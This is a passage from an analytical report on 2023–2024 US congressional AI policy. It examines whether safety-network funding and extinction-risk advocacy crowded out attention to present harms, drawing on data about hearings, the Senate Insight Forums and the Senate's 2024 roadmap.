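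Open Philanthropy itself puts the biosecurity gift to RAND at $14 million, and its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of Politico's story. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend these gifts. He had been CSET's founding director and a technology official in the Biden White House, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

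The investigation describes an email that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher who testified to a Senate subcommittee that September, sent on 19 April 2023. It went to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay's founder, and contained a detailed licensing proposal meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott claimed to have shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, said it was "not a RAND report", and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said that Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was unfinished. Hiday also said that Open Philanthropy's money did not affect RAND's recommendations.

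The email is good evidence that someone at a think tank with new money for AI risk was quietly trying to get Congress to adopt licensing. It is weaker evidence that the effort had an effect, because the figure of 40 is Alstott's own and staffers receive many proposals they never use. Blumenthal and Hawley included licensing in their framework months later, but by then Sam Altman had publicly asked Congress for it, so they could have got the idea from at least two sources.

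### The critics' own resources

Accountability researchers also had wealthy backers. The Ford and MacArthur foundations had made grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI for the People, a nonprofit concerned with racial justice in technology. On 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, ten foundations pledged more than $200 million to AI work in the public interest. The pledge was larger than all the grants in the table combined, but it was for future spending and came too late to fund anyone working in a Senate office that summer.

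Both sums also look smaller next to the nearly $69 million that five large technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2022 alone. Lazzaro (2023) gives that figure for comparison in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

The critics were more clearly behind in staff. Politico reported that in late September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Data for Black Lives, Public Citizen, the Algorithmic Justice League and other groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about civil rights and existing AI systems, which Senator Cory Booker attended. An afternoon briefing gives a group less contact with an office than a fellow who works there every day. Deborah Raji told Politico that the effective altruists were "much more coordinated" than this loose alliance. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a critic of the network called the money for AI fellows and staff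 "overwhelmingly lopsided". The evidence supports that claim better than the broader claim that the critics were poor.

### What money and access can prove

Politico showed who paid, where the fellows worked and what at least one researcher wanted from Congress. It did not identify a bill on bias that an office shelved or a hearing on surveillance that a committee cancelled. The critics it quoted in October 2023 mostly made predictions. Raji said the focus on existential risk was "going to lead to" unsuitable policies, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that it would steer Congress away from systems already in use. These predictions were reasonable, but they don't show that a diversion had already happened.

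Causation could also run the other way. Fellows had to find an office that would take them, and a senator who already worried about engineered viruses or runaway AI was more likely to choose a fellow with the same worries. Funders also choose people who share their concerns. If Open Philanthropy gave money to researchers who already favoured licensing, the money let them do more work without changing their views.

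However, the lack of examples does not prove that nothing was lost. If a staffer has time to propose only one briefing and picks biological weapons over tenant screening, nobody records the briefing that did not happen. To find such displacement, a reporter would need drafts of a bill from before and after a fellow arrived, or former staff willing to describe what they dropped and why. Even counting the people involved is difficult in the executive branch. According to a letter in the files of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), federal agencies do not have to report to the government's personnel office when they borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the 1970 law that lets outside organisations pay such salaries.

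### Disclosures after 2023

The network soon began to lobby openly. The Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and each spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of the year, according to a Politico article, *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. This lobbying did not guarantee influence. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a later Politico story, describes how IBM and Meta led a countercampaign. Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement, now said that being scared of advanced models was not enough "to do legislation".

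In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts for Executive Order 14110, especially for its section on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both accounts appear in a September 2024 letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). These accounts are the best evidence that the network affected official policy, but they concern text that went into the order. The displacement charge requires evidence that officials left out or weakened protections.

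Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, had opened an inquiry that July into outside funding of government AI staff. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, he objected to Moskovitz's fellows and to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for funding associates' posts in the White House science office while it worked on algorithmic discrimination. This complaint was very different from Raji's. The office produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the Blueprint, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" as Schmidt. If Cruz's account is right, the same approach had also brought outside money to an office working on present harms.

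In 2023, Zwetsloot left open how much of Horizon's money still came from its first patron. Tax filings later provided a partial answer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of those filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million (39%), all in 2023. Most of the rest came through donor-advised funds, which make grants in their own name with money from donors whom the filings do not identify. Horizon says it has many donors, which may be true, but outsiders cannot check how independent of Moskovitz its funding is.

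More recent reporting has looked mainly at computer chips. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Its main examples concern limits on chip exports to China, including a 2025 bill from Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon replied that host organisations decide what fellows do, and a source close to the institute said that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism. If these examples are typical, the fellows' work does not fit neatly on either side of the 2023 dispute.

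The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny, while at the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it. Buchanan said he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper cautioned that such ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's views.

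Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The same year, Moskovitz moved a stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to the couple's charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The political attacks continued. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes Trump administration officials denouncing effective altruism to discredit worries about AI before they lead to legislation. Raji and Venkatasubramanian had criticised the same movement because they wanted Congress to regulate the AI systems already in use.

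## Congressional hearings: subjects and witnesses

If the safety network's money and staff changed what Congress cared about, that should show in what committees discussed and whom they invited to testify. Hearings also take up lawmakers' time, which the critics said was scarce.

### The 2023 hearings by subject

TRP's *Federal Activity Tracker* (2024), dated 11 January 2024, lists 37 congressional hearings on AI from 2023, 16 in the House and 21 in the Senate. It gives each hearing's title, committee and date but not its witnesses, so the counts below are based only on titles. Each hearing is counted once, under the main subject its title names. Hearings whose titles mention the armed forces, intelligence, security, China, American leadership or the national interest count as defence and competitiveness, even if the titles also mention something else. Hearings whose titles name no particular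 subject, such as "Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities", count as general.

| Main subject in the title | House | Senate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights and bias | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Work | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy and personal data | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Elections, scams and creative or inventive work | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Defence, security and competitiveness | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| AI in one industry, such as health care or farming | 3 | 3 | 6 |
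| Government's own use of AI and White House policy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| General | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Catastrophic or extinction risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 21 | 37 |

None of the hearing titles mentions extinction, existential risk or loss of control. Only three concern rights, work or privacy, so the critics were right that these subjects got little time of their own, but 11 concern defence or competitiveness. If one subject crowded out the others in 2023, the titles point more to rivalry with China and the Pentagon's needs than to extinction risk.

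The dates don't show a turn away from present harms either. Seven of the 37 hearings took place before the extinction statement of 30 May and 30 after it. The three hearings mainly about rights, work or privacy were all held after the statement, on 13 June, 18 October and 31 October. Committees might still have held more hearings on these subjects if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Titles are a rough guide to what hearings covered, and sorting by them can hide discussion of both catastrophic risk and present harms. Much of the 19 September Senate Homeland Security subcommittee hearing, "Advanced Technology: Examining Threats to National Security", was about catastrophic risk, but the sorting rule would put it under defence. TRP's list omits this hearing, and including it would bring the total to 38. The Senate hearing "Artificial Intelligence in Government" is counted here under government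 use, although its chair opened with bias and privacy.

The list seems fairly complete otherwise. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, calls the 25 July hearing the Senate Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, and TRP also lists five by that date. But the list includes only hearings that took place, so it would omit any that a committee planned and then dropped, and those would be the clearest sign of displacement.

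### Altman, Marcus and Montgomery on 16 May

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held three of the eight general hearings as part of "Oversight of AI", the year's most visible series. Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. The witnesses on 16 May were Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has long criticised the reliability of AI systems. That hearing took place seven weeks after the pause letter and two weeks before the extinction statement.

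Blumenthal began by playing a computer-generated copy of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT about the misuse of personal data, disinformation and algorithms that perpetuate discrimination. In his own remarks, he listed housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud among the harms of AI, and said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

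*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that Blumenthal raised extinction by quoting an old line of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs, and Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said only that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that things could "go quite wrong".

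The subcommittee chair took a sentence about the end of humanity and turned it into a question about employment. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction risk already dominated the Senate's AI agenda by May, though it is not evidence about what happened after the statement came out.

The other senators mostly asked about current or imminent harms. Akin Gump (2023), a law firm that summarised the session senator by senator, reports questions about election misinformation, advertising based on personal data, payment for musicians, the survival of local news, a national privacy law and the power of a few large companies. It lists the main concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, privacy, and economic and job security. Such a summary can omit passing remarks about catastrophe, but is unlikely to omit the main theme of a hearing.

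The critics' complaint about licensing has more support. Altman proposed licences for powerful models in his opening statement, and Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the simplest solution was an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Altman and Marcus said yes. Montgomery said no, because existing regulators could act in their own fields. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with tests for bias where the risks were high. Marcus also warned that a badly run agency might do little except "keep out the little players", and Deborah Raji later made a similar point to Politico. Senators heard these arguments at a hearing where extinction was hardly discussed.

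### Amodei, Bengio and Russell on 25 July

The mood was different at the hearing ten weeks later, where the witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Each had signed the pause letter, the extinction statement or both. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal opened by saying that people in Connecticut were gripped by the image of an out-of-control device copying itself and perhaps creating pandemic viruses. He said the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced those fears, including the fear of human extinction.

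All three witnesses mentioned present harms, then turned to the risks of more capable AI. Amodei covered bias, privacy and misinformation as short-term risks in his written testimony, but used his opening remarks to warn that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks. Bengio named discrimination as an immediate risk before turning to the loss of control over superhuman AI. He asked for licences, independent audits and secure laboratories to develop defences against rogue systems. Russell said that bias, disinformation and the effects on employment were already well recognised and that he was happy to discuss them, but that most of his work over the past decade had been on how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

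This was close to what the critics described. The experts treated bias as a problem that needed no explanation, so a senator who knew little about it would not have learned much from them.

The senators, however, asked about other subjects. Blumenthal first asked about threats to the 2024 election. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic and what would happen if a company joined a chatbot to a search engine that depends on people's attention. Amy Klobuchar asked about fake campaign videos and fraudsters who imitate a grandchild's voice. Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and about songwriters whose work AI systems imitate. She also came closest to the subject of bias in the first round, when she said that the country singer Martina McBride had to refresh a list of suggested country songs 13 times before one by a woman appeared.

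In the second round, Blumenthal returned to superhuman AI and asked whether defences against it were within reach. Hawley asked about computer chips and a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and then about OpenAI's contractors in Kenya, who had screened descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT. He read out their average pay, between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, called it "disgusting, immoral labor exploitation" and put a newspaper article about it into the record. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had complained in March that the pause letter ignored the exploitation of workers. Hawley, a Republican, raised the issue with a panel whose members had all signed warnings about advanced AI.

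Accounts of the day differ so much that readers might think they describe different hearings:

- The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commends the witnesses and senators for their "substantive discussion of existential risks", and mentions privacy, misinformation and jobs as other topics.
- *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a "surprising amount" of the hearing was about extinction and related topics.
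- The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders* puts election security first.
- The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) stresses the role of Big Tech, supply chains and jobs moved abroad.

All four accounts are accurate but incomplete. A researcher who relied on the first two would code the hearing as "extinction", but one who relied on the senators' press releases would not. The transcript supports a reading between these, because catastrophic risk took up most of the witnesses' opening statements and a good part of Blumenthal's time, while the other senators largely pursued subjects they already cared about.

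### Whom the subcommittee invited

The witnesses at the third session of 2023, on 12 September, were William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). Of the year's nine witnesses, five were company executives and four were academics, and none spoke for a civil rights group or a union.

This is good evidence that the critics' allies were missing from the most prominent hearings on AI, but weaker evidence of why. Executives held two of the three seats in May, two of three in September and only one of three in July, the session at which extinction featured most. Apart from the chief executives, the witnesses worried about losing control of AI were Bengio and Russell. If critics lost seats in this series because of extinction talk, it was probably in July, and they lost at most two or three.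 In May and September, the more obvious competitors for a seat were OpenAI, IBM, NVIDIA and Microsoft.

The series continued into 2024 with hearings on journalism, election deepfakes and the views of company insiders. Margaret Mitchell, an accountability researcher who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", testified at the last of these, but not in 2023, when senators were first forming their views. Two of the three later hearings were about present harms or harms expected within months, which would be surprising if the July 2023 hearing had turned the subcommittee's attention to extinction risk.

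### Leach's study of the six sessions

Leach also examined what people said at all six hearings, which had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, such as industry, academia, media or government. Leach then did a thematic analysis, marking passages of text, mostly about three lines long, and grouping similar ones to find recurring ideas. While marking passages, Leach also took notes on the understandings of AI that speakers shared.

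Three ideas came up repeatedly. Industry witnesses introduced them, and senators often took them over:

1. AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman spoke of tools that might one day help cure cancer, and admitted that current systems could not do this. Senators tended to repeat such hopes without the qualification.
2. AI is inevitable. Dally said that the "genie is already out of the bottle", and Blumenthal told the July hearing that he did not think a pause in development was going to happen.
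3. American companies are building AI that carries American values, so strict rules would help China. Leach calls this "AI nationalism".

Extinction is not on the list. Leach argues that the hearings neglected present harms, including discrimination, environmental damage and automated scams against older people, but attributes this neglect to the industry's promises. AI's current faults seem acceptable if it is going to cure cancer, and there is little point in asking whether to build it if nobody can stop it.

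Leach's study draws heavily on Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two of the leading critics in the 2023 dispute, and describes AI models as machines that copy and do not understand. A writer with these sympathies might be expected to blame talk of extinction, which makes it more interesting that Leach blames talk of benefits instead. Even the inevitability theme includes warnings. Leach quotes Altman's worst fears and Blumenthal's remark that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, and is struck that neither man wanted to slow development.

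Leach's list of themes omits extinction, but the study's method limits what we can conclude from that. Leach looked for ideas that rest on familiar visions of technological progress or on the industry's version of the public interest. Someone who looks for these will probably find them, and may pay less attention to a fear that came largely from academics such as Bengio. Leach also did not count how often each theme occurred, so extinction could have taken up a good deal of the July session without making the list.

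The text says in one place that 21 people testified, but in another that industry representatives were ten of sixteen participants. The appendix names 21 people and places eight of them only in the technology industry. Another five, including Bengio, Marcus and Mitchell, had past or partial ties to the industry. So 13 of the 21 (62%) had some connection with it, but only eight (38%) simply represented it. Leach's claim that the industry dominated the witness list fits the 2023 sessions better than the whole series, because three of the later witnesses came from the media business and one was New Hampshire's secretary of state.

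### The Homeland Security hearing of 19 September

TRP's list leaves out the critics' best example from the hearings. A Senate subcommittee on emerging threats heard from Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank; Jeff Alstott of RAND; and Dewey Murdick of CSET. Open Philanthropy funded both RAND and CSET, and Alstott had circulated a licensing proposal among congressional staff that spring.

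Alstott told the senators that existing AI could help people not working for any government to plan biological attacks capable of causing pandemics. He wanted the government to know about every computing cluster with more than 10,000 advanced chips. He also wanted independent assessors to examine the most powerful models before, during and after training, so that the release of a model judged unsafe could be delayed. Asked about the danger from terrorists, he said that RAND was still measuring it in an experiment that compared teams with and without AI tools.

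Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the testimony had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul". He doubted that senators could understand the technical stages well enough to write safeguards into a bill, and suggested putting one person or agency in charge of the whole effort. His response matched critics' fear that experts from a well-funded network would describe a catastrophe and worried senators would look for a new authority to prevent it.

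Romney had said in his opening statement, before any witness spoke, that he was more terrified than hopeful about AI, so the witnesses strengthened a fear he already had. They also disagreed with one another. Murdick thought that information about dangerous pathogens was already so easy to find that chatbots were not the most urgent problem, and that screening orders for synthetic DNA probably mattered more. He said that superintelligent systems did not exist and that nobody really knew how to build them. He asked for mandatory and voluntary reporting of harm from AI, because every day of delay meant less information, and urged people concerned with today's threats to find common ground with those concerned about existential risks. Accountability researchers wanted some of this too.

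The chair, Maggie Hassan, justified the hearing on grounds that run against the claim that extinction risk displaced present harms. She said that Congress had paid considerable attention to many of AI's public safety risks but that there had been "less focus on so-called catastrophic risks" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). She was arguing for her own subject, so she was not a disinterested judge. Still, she thought catastrophic risk was getting less attention even in late September, after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the July hearing.

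This hearing also probably didn't take time away from bias or surveillance. The subcommittee handles emerging threats and government spending, and the same session covered armed drones, fentanyl and quantum computers. Without the alarm about AI, its members would more likely have spent the afternoon on another security threat than on tenant screening.

### Hearings on bias, civil liberties and creative work

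On the day Altman testified, the full Homeland Security committee held its own hearing on AI in government. One of its five witnesses was Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, the kind of group that was missing from "Oversight of AI". The chair, Gary Peters, and the senior Republican, Rand Paul, had different concerns, but both were about what the government was already doing. Peters warned that bias in AI could have severe implications, that algorithms often lack transparency and that privacy law had not anticipated how much data they collect. He discussed inventories of the AI systems that agencies already used, continuing audits and standards for responsible use. Paul complained that agencies were using AI to monitor and suppress lawful speech.

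According to Akin Gump's lists, 13 senators took part in the hearing with Altman and eight in the one with the civil liberties lawyer, although the first was held by a subcommittee and the second by a full committee. Alex Padilla and Jon Ossoff attended both. The second hearing, on present harms, may have lost attention to the more exciting one with Altman on the same day. But Altman ran the company behind ChatGPT and mostly answered questions about jobs, elections and privacy, so extinction risk can't explain much of any such loss.

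The next day a House subcommittee held a hearing on copyright, where three of the five witnesses were a composer, a songwriter and a photographer. Ashley Irwin, president of the Society of Composers and Lyricists, asked that AI companies obtain artists' consent, credit them and pay them. He called generative AI an existential threat, meaning a threat to the livelihoods of people who write music. The three witnesses did not represent a union, but they spoke for workers whose income was at stake. The critics' allies did, then, testify in Congress in 2023, but more often in hearings on a particular use of AI than in the series meant to produce general rules for it.

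## The Senate AI Insight Forums: subjects and seats

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer said the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough to deal with AI. As an alternative, he hosted the AI Insight Forums with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. These were nine closed meetings between September and December where invited guests talked to senators and their staff. The hosts could choose subjects and guests regardless of committee remits, so the forums show more directly than the hearings what the Senate's leaders thought important.

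The press could not attend. Most of what outsiders know comes from written statements, from guests who talked afterwards, and from Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), which lists the guests and subjects of each meeting.

### Nine subjects and 165 seats

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum on AI in general | 22 |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
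| 1 November | The workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending, housing and health care | 16 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
| 6 December | Risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 |
| Total | | 165 |

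One of the nine forums, with 17 of the 165 seats (10%), was about long-term risk. Five forums, with 84 seats (51%), covered work, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, and transparency and copyright, which are mostly matters of present harm. The forums on innovation and national security together had 42 seats. Competitiveness and defence got more space than extinction, as they did in the titles of the year's hearings.

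The total counts seats rather than people because a few guests attended twice. The Senate's own list names 31 people for the opening forum, apparently because it includes colleagues of the main guests, such as Nick Clegg alongside Mark Zuckerberg from Meta. Including those colleagues brings the total to 174 seats, and long-term risk still accounts for about 10% of them.

Schumer's list of ten topics in June, three weeks after the extinction statement, already included "guarding against doomsday scenarios", so the campaign may well have got the subject onto the list. Another topic on the list, "AI's role in our social world", never got a forum under that name. If long-term risk displaced a forum on present harms, it might have been this one. But the elections forum covered some of the same issues, and two other slots went to innovation and national security.

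A forum's subject also does not reliably show which camp its guests belonged to. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute attended the innovation forum, as did Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had both worked on the Blueprint.

### Industry, civil society and unions

The first six forums had 108 guests. Miller counted 44 from industry (41%), nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities (13%). The civil society category includes the conservative Heritage Foundation as well as civil rights groups and unions, so it doesn't measure how many guests were critics of the industry.

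Unions had 13 of the 127 seats (10%) at the first seven forums, including five at the workforce forum. That share was small, but higher than at the 2023 "Oversight of AI" hearings, where none of the nine witnesses represented a union.

The balance probably shifted towards industry at the end. Of the 21 guests at the forum on national security, two came from civil liberties groups and one from a union, while most of the others came from technology and defence. Schumer referred to China eight times in his opening remarks there, which ran to about 450 words.

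### The first forum and its audience

More than 65 senators attended the opening forum, and Horizon fellows were among the staff in the room. No later forum drew nearly as large an audience. According to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*, 13 of the 22 guests were chief executives of technology companies, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. Senators had to submit their questions to them in writing.

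Venkatasubramanian told The Daily Beast that the first forum set the tone and showed "whose voices Congress is taking more seriously". Deborah Raji, one of the few researchers invited, suspected that officials wrongly assumed academics and advocates knew less about the technology. Josh Hawley, who himself wanted licensing, called it ridiculous that "monopolists" were telling senators how to shape the rules.

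Musk warned the senators about risks to civilization, according to a person in the room cited in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023). Ryan-Mosely noted in MIT Technology Review that early coverage of the meeting gave such warnings a lot of attention. But the guests also discussed deepfakes in elections, high-risk uses of AI, jobs, national security and privacy, so the coverage may have made extinction look like a larger part of the day than it was.

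Far fewer senators were attending by the time the forums reached long-term risk. Besides the hosts, Miller lists 11 senators who came to at least one of the two forums on 8 November, five on 29 November, five at the forum on national security, and two, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, at the forum on doomsday scenarios. However, the room for that last forum was more crowded than usual with guests and congressional staff. Staff do much of the work on bills, so the number of senators probably understates the interest.

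A seat at the first forum clearly mattered more than a seat at any other, since two-thirds of the Senate attended. This supports the critics' case against the executives more than their case against extinction talk, because the first forum was a general one full of chief executives.

### The fourth forum and Clearview AI

The forum on high-impact uses came closest to what accountability researchers had been asking for. Margaret Mitchell and Arvind Narayanan attended, as did Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms, and Lisa Rice, head of the National Fair Housing Alliance. The subjects included discrimination law, facial recognition, hiring software, audits and AI in medicine.

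Narayanan argued that some products, such as software that analyses video of job candidates, are useless for everyone, whether or not they discriminate. In his written statement, he suggested that lawmakers consider minimum performance standards for AI that makes especially consequential decisions. Such standards would catch a product that works equally badly for all applicants, which a test for bias alone would miss.

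The complaints afterwards were about time. The sixteen guests had two hours, enough for seven and a half minutes each, but they did not split it equally. Several people in the room told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, the chief executive of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, spoke for a notable amount of it. He reportedly said that Ukraine had used the company's software to identify Russian soldiers and that it had helped to find child predators. A labour leader replied that facial recognition had also been used to watch workers and unmask protesters.

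Dominique Harrison, a specialist in racial equity, wanted to say more about how banks' algorithms treat communities of color, but "there just wasn't enough time for me to raise my hand again". Mitchell wrote "EVERYTHING" when asked what else the forum should have discussed. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a centre for responsible AI at New York University, disliked the balance of the first forum but was glad that later ones included more diverse voices.

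Critics lost time at this forum to a company defending a product already in use and to banks describing the benefits of their own products, and none of the critics' complaints was about extinction.

### The eighth forum and the "p(doom)" question

Schumer opened the forum on long-term risk by recalling the pause letter. He asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly pathogen or could surpass the smartest humans (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). He said the goal was to discuss these risks "in concrete and sober terms", not to cause panic. The first hour was for risks and the second for solutions. His mention of the letter is good evidence that the campaign had reached the most powerful person in the Senate, whatever its effect on other subjects.

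Schumer then gave each of the 17 guests thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)". P(doom) is slang for the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, will be disastrous for humanity. One guest told Axios that the exercise was "kind of surreal" (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). Schumer confirmed that the topic had come up but would not give his own number.

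The answers were far apart:

- Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep control of advanced AI, put the probability in double digits. Bourgon's *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) set out why he expected people to lose control of very capable systems.
- Stuart Russell refused to give a number, because the outcome depends on what people decide and is not like the weather.
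- Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave a range instead. She compared the risk to other unproven ones, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.
- Some guests said zero. Russell told Miller that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI, and was a little surprised that the senators had invited them.

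Andrew Ng, who runs an AI investment fund, also had a seat. He called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). Schumer said afterwards that some guests had been less alarmed than he expected. So the hosts invited people who did not fear extinction to the one forum on the subject, and Russell complained that they had invited too many.

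Present harms came up even here. Okezue Bell, president of the nonprofit Fidutam, said discrimination and disinformation might "snowball" into much larger dangers. But the guests quickly dismissed the critics' worry that companies such as OpenAI wanted regulation to keep rivals out, and Raji was not there to defend it.

### Janet Haven's case for starting with current harms

Haven gave the senators the accountability camp's fullest answer to the doomsday framing, arguing that AI was already depriving workers of opportunities, producing racially biased medical treatment and leading to arbitrary decisions about benefits. Politicians who acted against nuclear war knew what nuclear weapons did to people, but Haven wrote that no comparable evidence justified giving AI's existential threat Congress's undivided attention. Hypothetical scenarios "should not distract Congress" from harms that Americans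 were suffering, Haven argued.

Haven did not ask Congress to ignore doomsday scenarios, which the statement treats as one part of a spectrum of risks. The proposal was to legislate on current harms first, because the same laws would help with later ones:

1. Congress requires developers to test their systems before release, assess the effects and report the results.
2. Regulators and researchers use those powers on present problems such as discrimination.
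3. When a new danger appears, the people and methods to find it are already in place.

Transparency rules could work in the same way. If developers had to disclose their training data, officials could see what to leave out to keep a model from producing instructions for chemical weapons. Haven also wanted the law to preserve the option of not using a system at all. That option would protect a tenant from a bad screening program and might also appeal to someone who feared losing control of AI.

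This is a better argument for doing both than a general appeal to balance, because it is based on specific tools that both camps want, but it has two weaknesses. First, Haven calls hypothetical AI threats unprovable and unfalsifiable by definition, but then praises researchers for testing whether AI could help create new poisons and bioweapons. If they can test for that, at least some catastrophic risks are open to evidence. Second, a law built around discrimination might require the wrong tests for catastrophic risks. An audit of hiring software compares how it treats different groups of applicants, which would not reveal whether a model could help someone make a virus.

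Schumer accepted part of the case. His *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) called for guardrails against "short-term risks like bias and mis/disinformation" as well as long-term ones, but he did not say that the short-term risks should come first. He also said that the federal government had a role in research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend.

### The roadmap of May 2024

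The four hosts published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This 31-page roadmap makes suggestions to the Senate's committees and has no legal force. Its firmest request is for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, as soon as possible. On risks, it mostly asks committees to "consider" or "explore".

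| Issue | What the roadmap suggests |
|---|---|
| Bias | Explore how AI affects different parts of the population, and fill any gaps in existing law |
| Privacy | Pass a strong, comprehensive federal privacy law that limits data collection and covers data brokers |
| Work | Write laws on training and retraining, and measure how automation affects jobs |
| Liability | Consider whether developers and users need clearer rules on who answers for harm |
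| Dangerous capabilities | Work out when the government should require tests before a model's release |
| AGI | Define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, and develop a policy to match |
| Powerful AI in an adversary's hands | Develop rules for when to restrict exports of a system or classify it as secret |

The roadmap gives more space to present harms than to long-term risk, and the privacy law is a more definite goal than anything in it on AGI. It does not propose the licensing that critics had feared. But its language on discrimination is vague and weak. It "acknowledges that some have concerns" about AI having a worse effect on some groups, though several guests had documented the problem.

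Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, pointed out that the word "bias" appears only three times in the roadmap, twice in the appendix. Words for extinction also appear three times ("doomsday" twice and "existential" once), again with two in the appendix. Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) reported that the roadmap made no mention of extinction risks. The roadmap does not use the word "extinction", but its introduction refers to "potential doomsday scenarios". Word counts are a crude measure, since the passage on AGI uses none of these terms.

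Readers disagreed about how much fear of catastrophe the roadmap contained. Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected responses in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research centre wary of regulation, objected to provisions on "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks", such as one that would treat some AI systems like nuclear secrets. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, praised the roadmap for avoiding "AI scaremongering".

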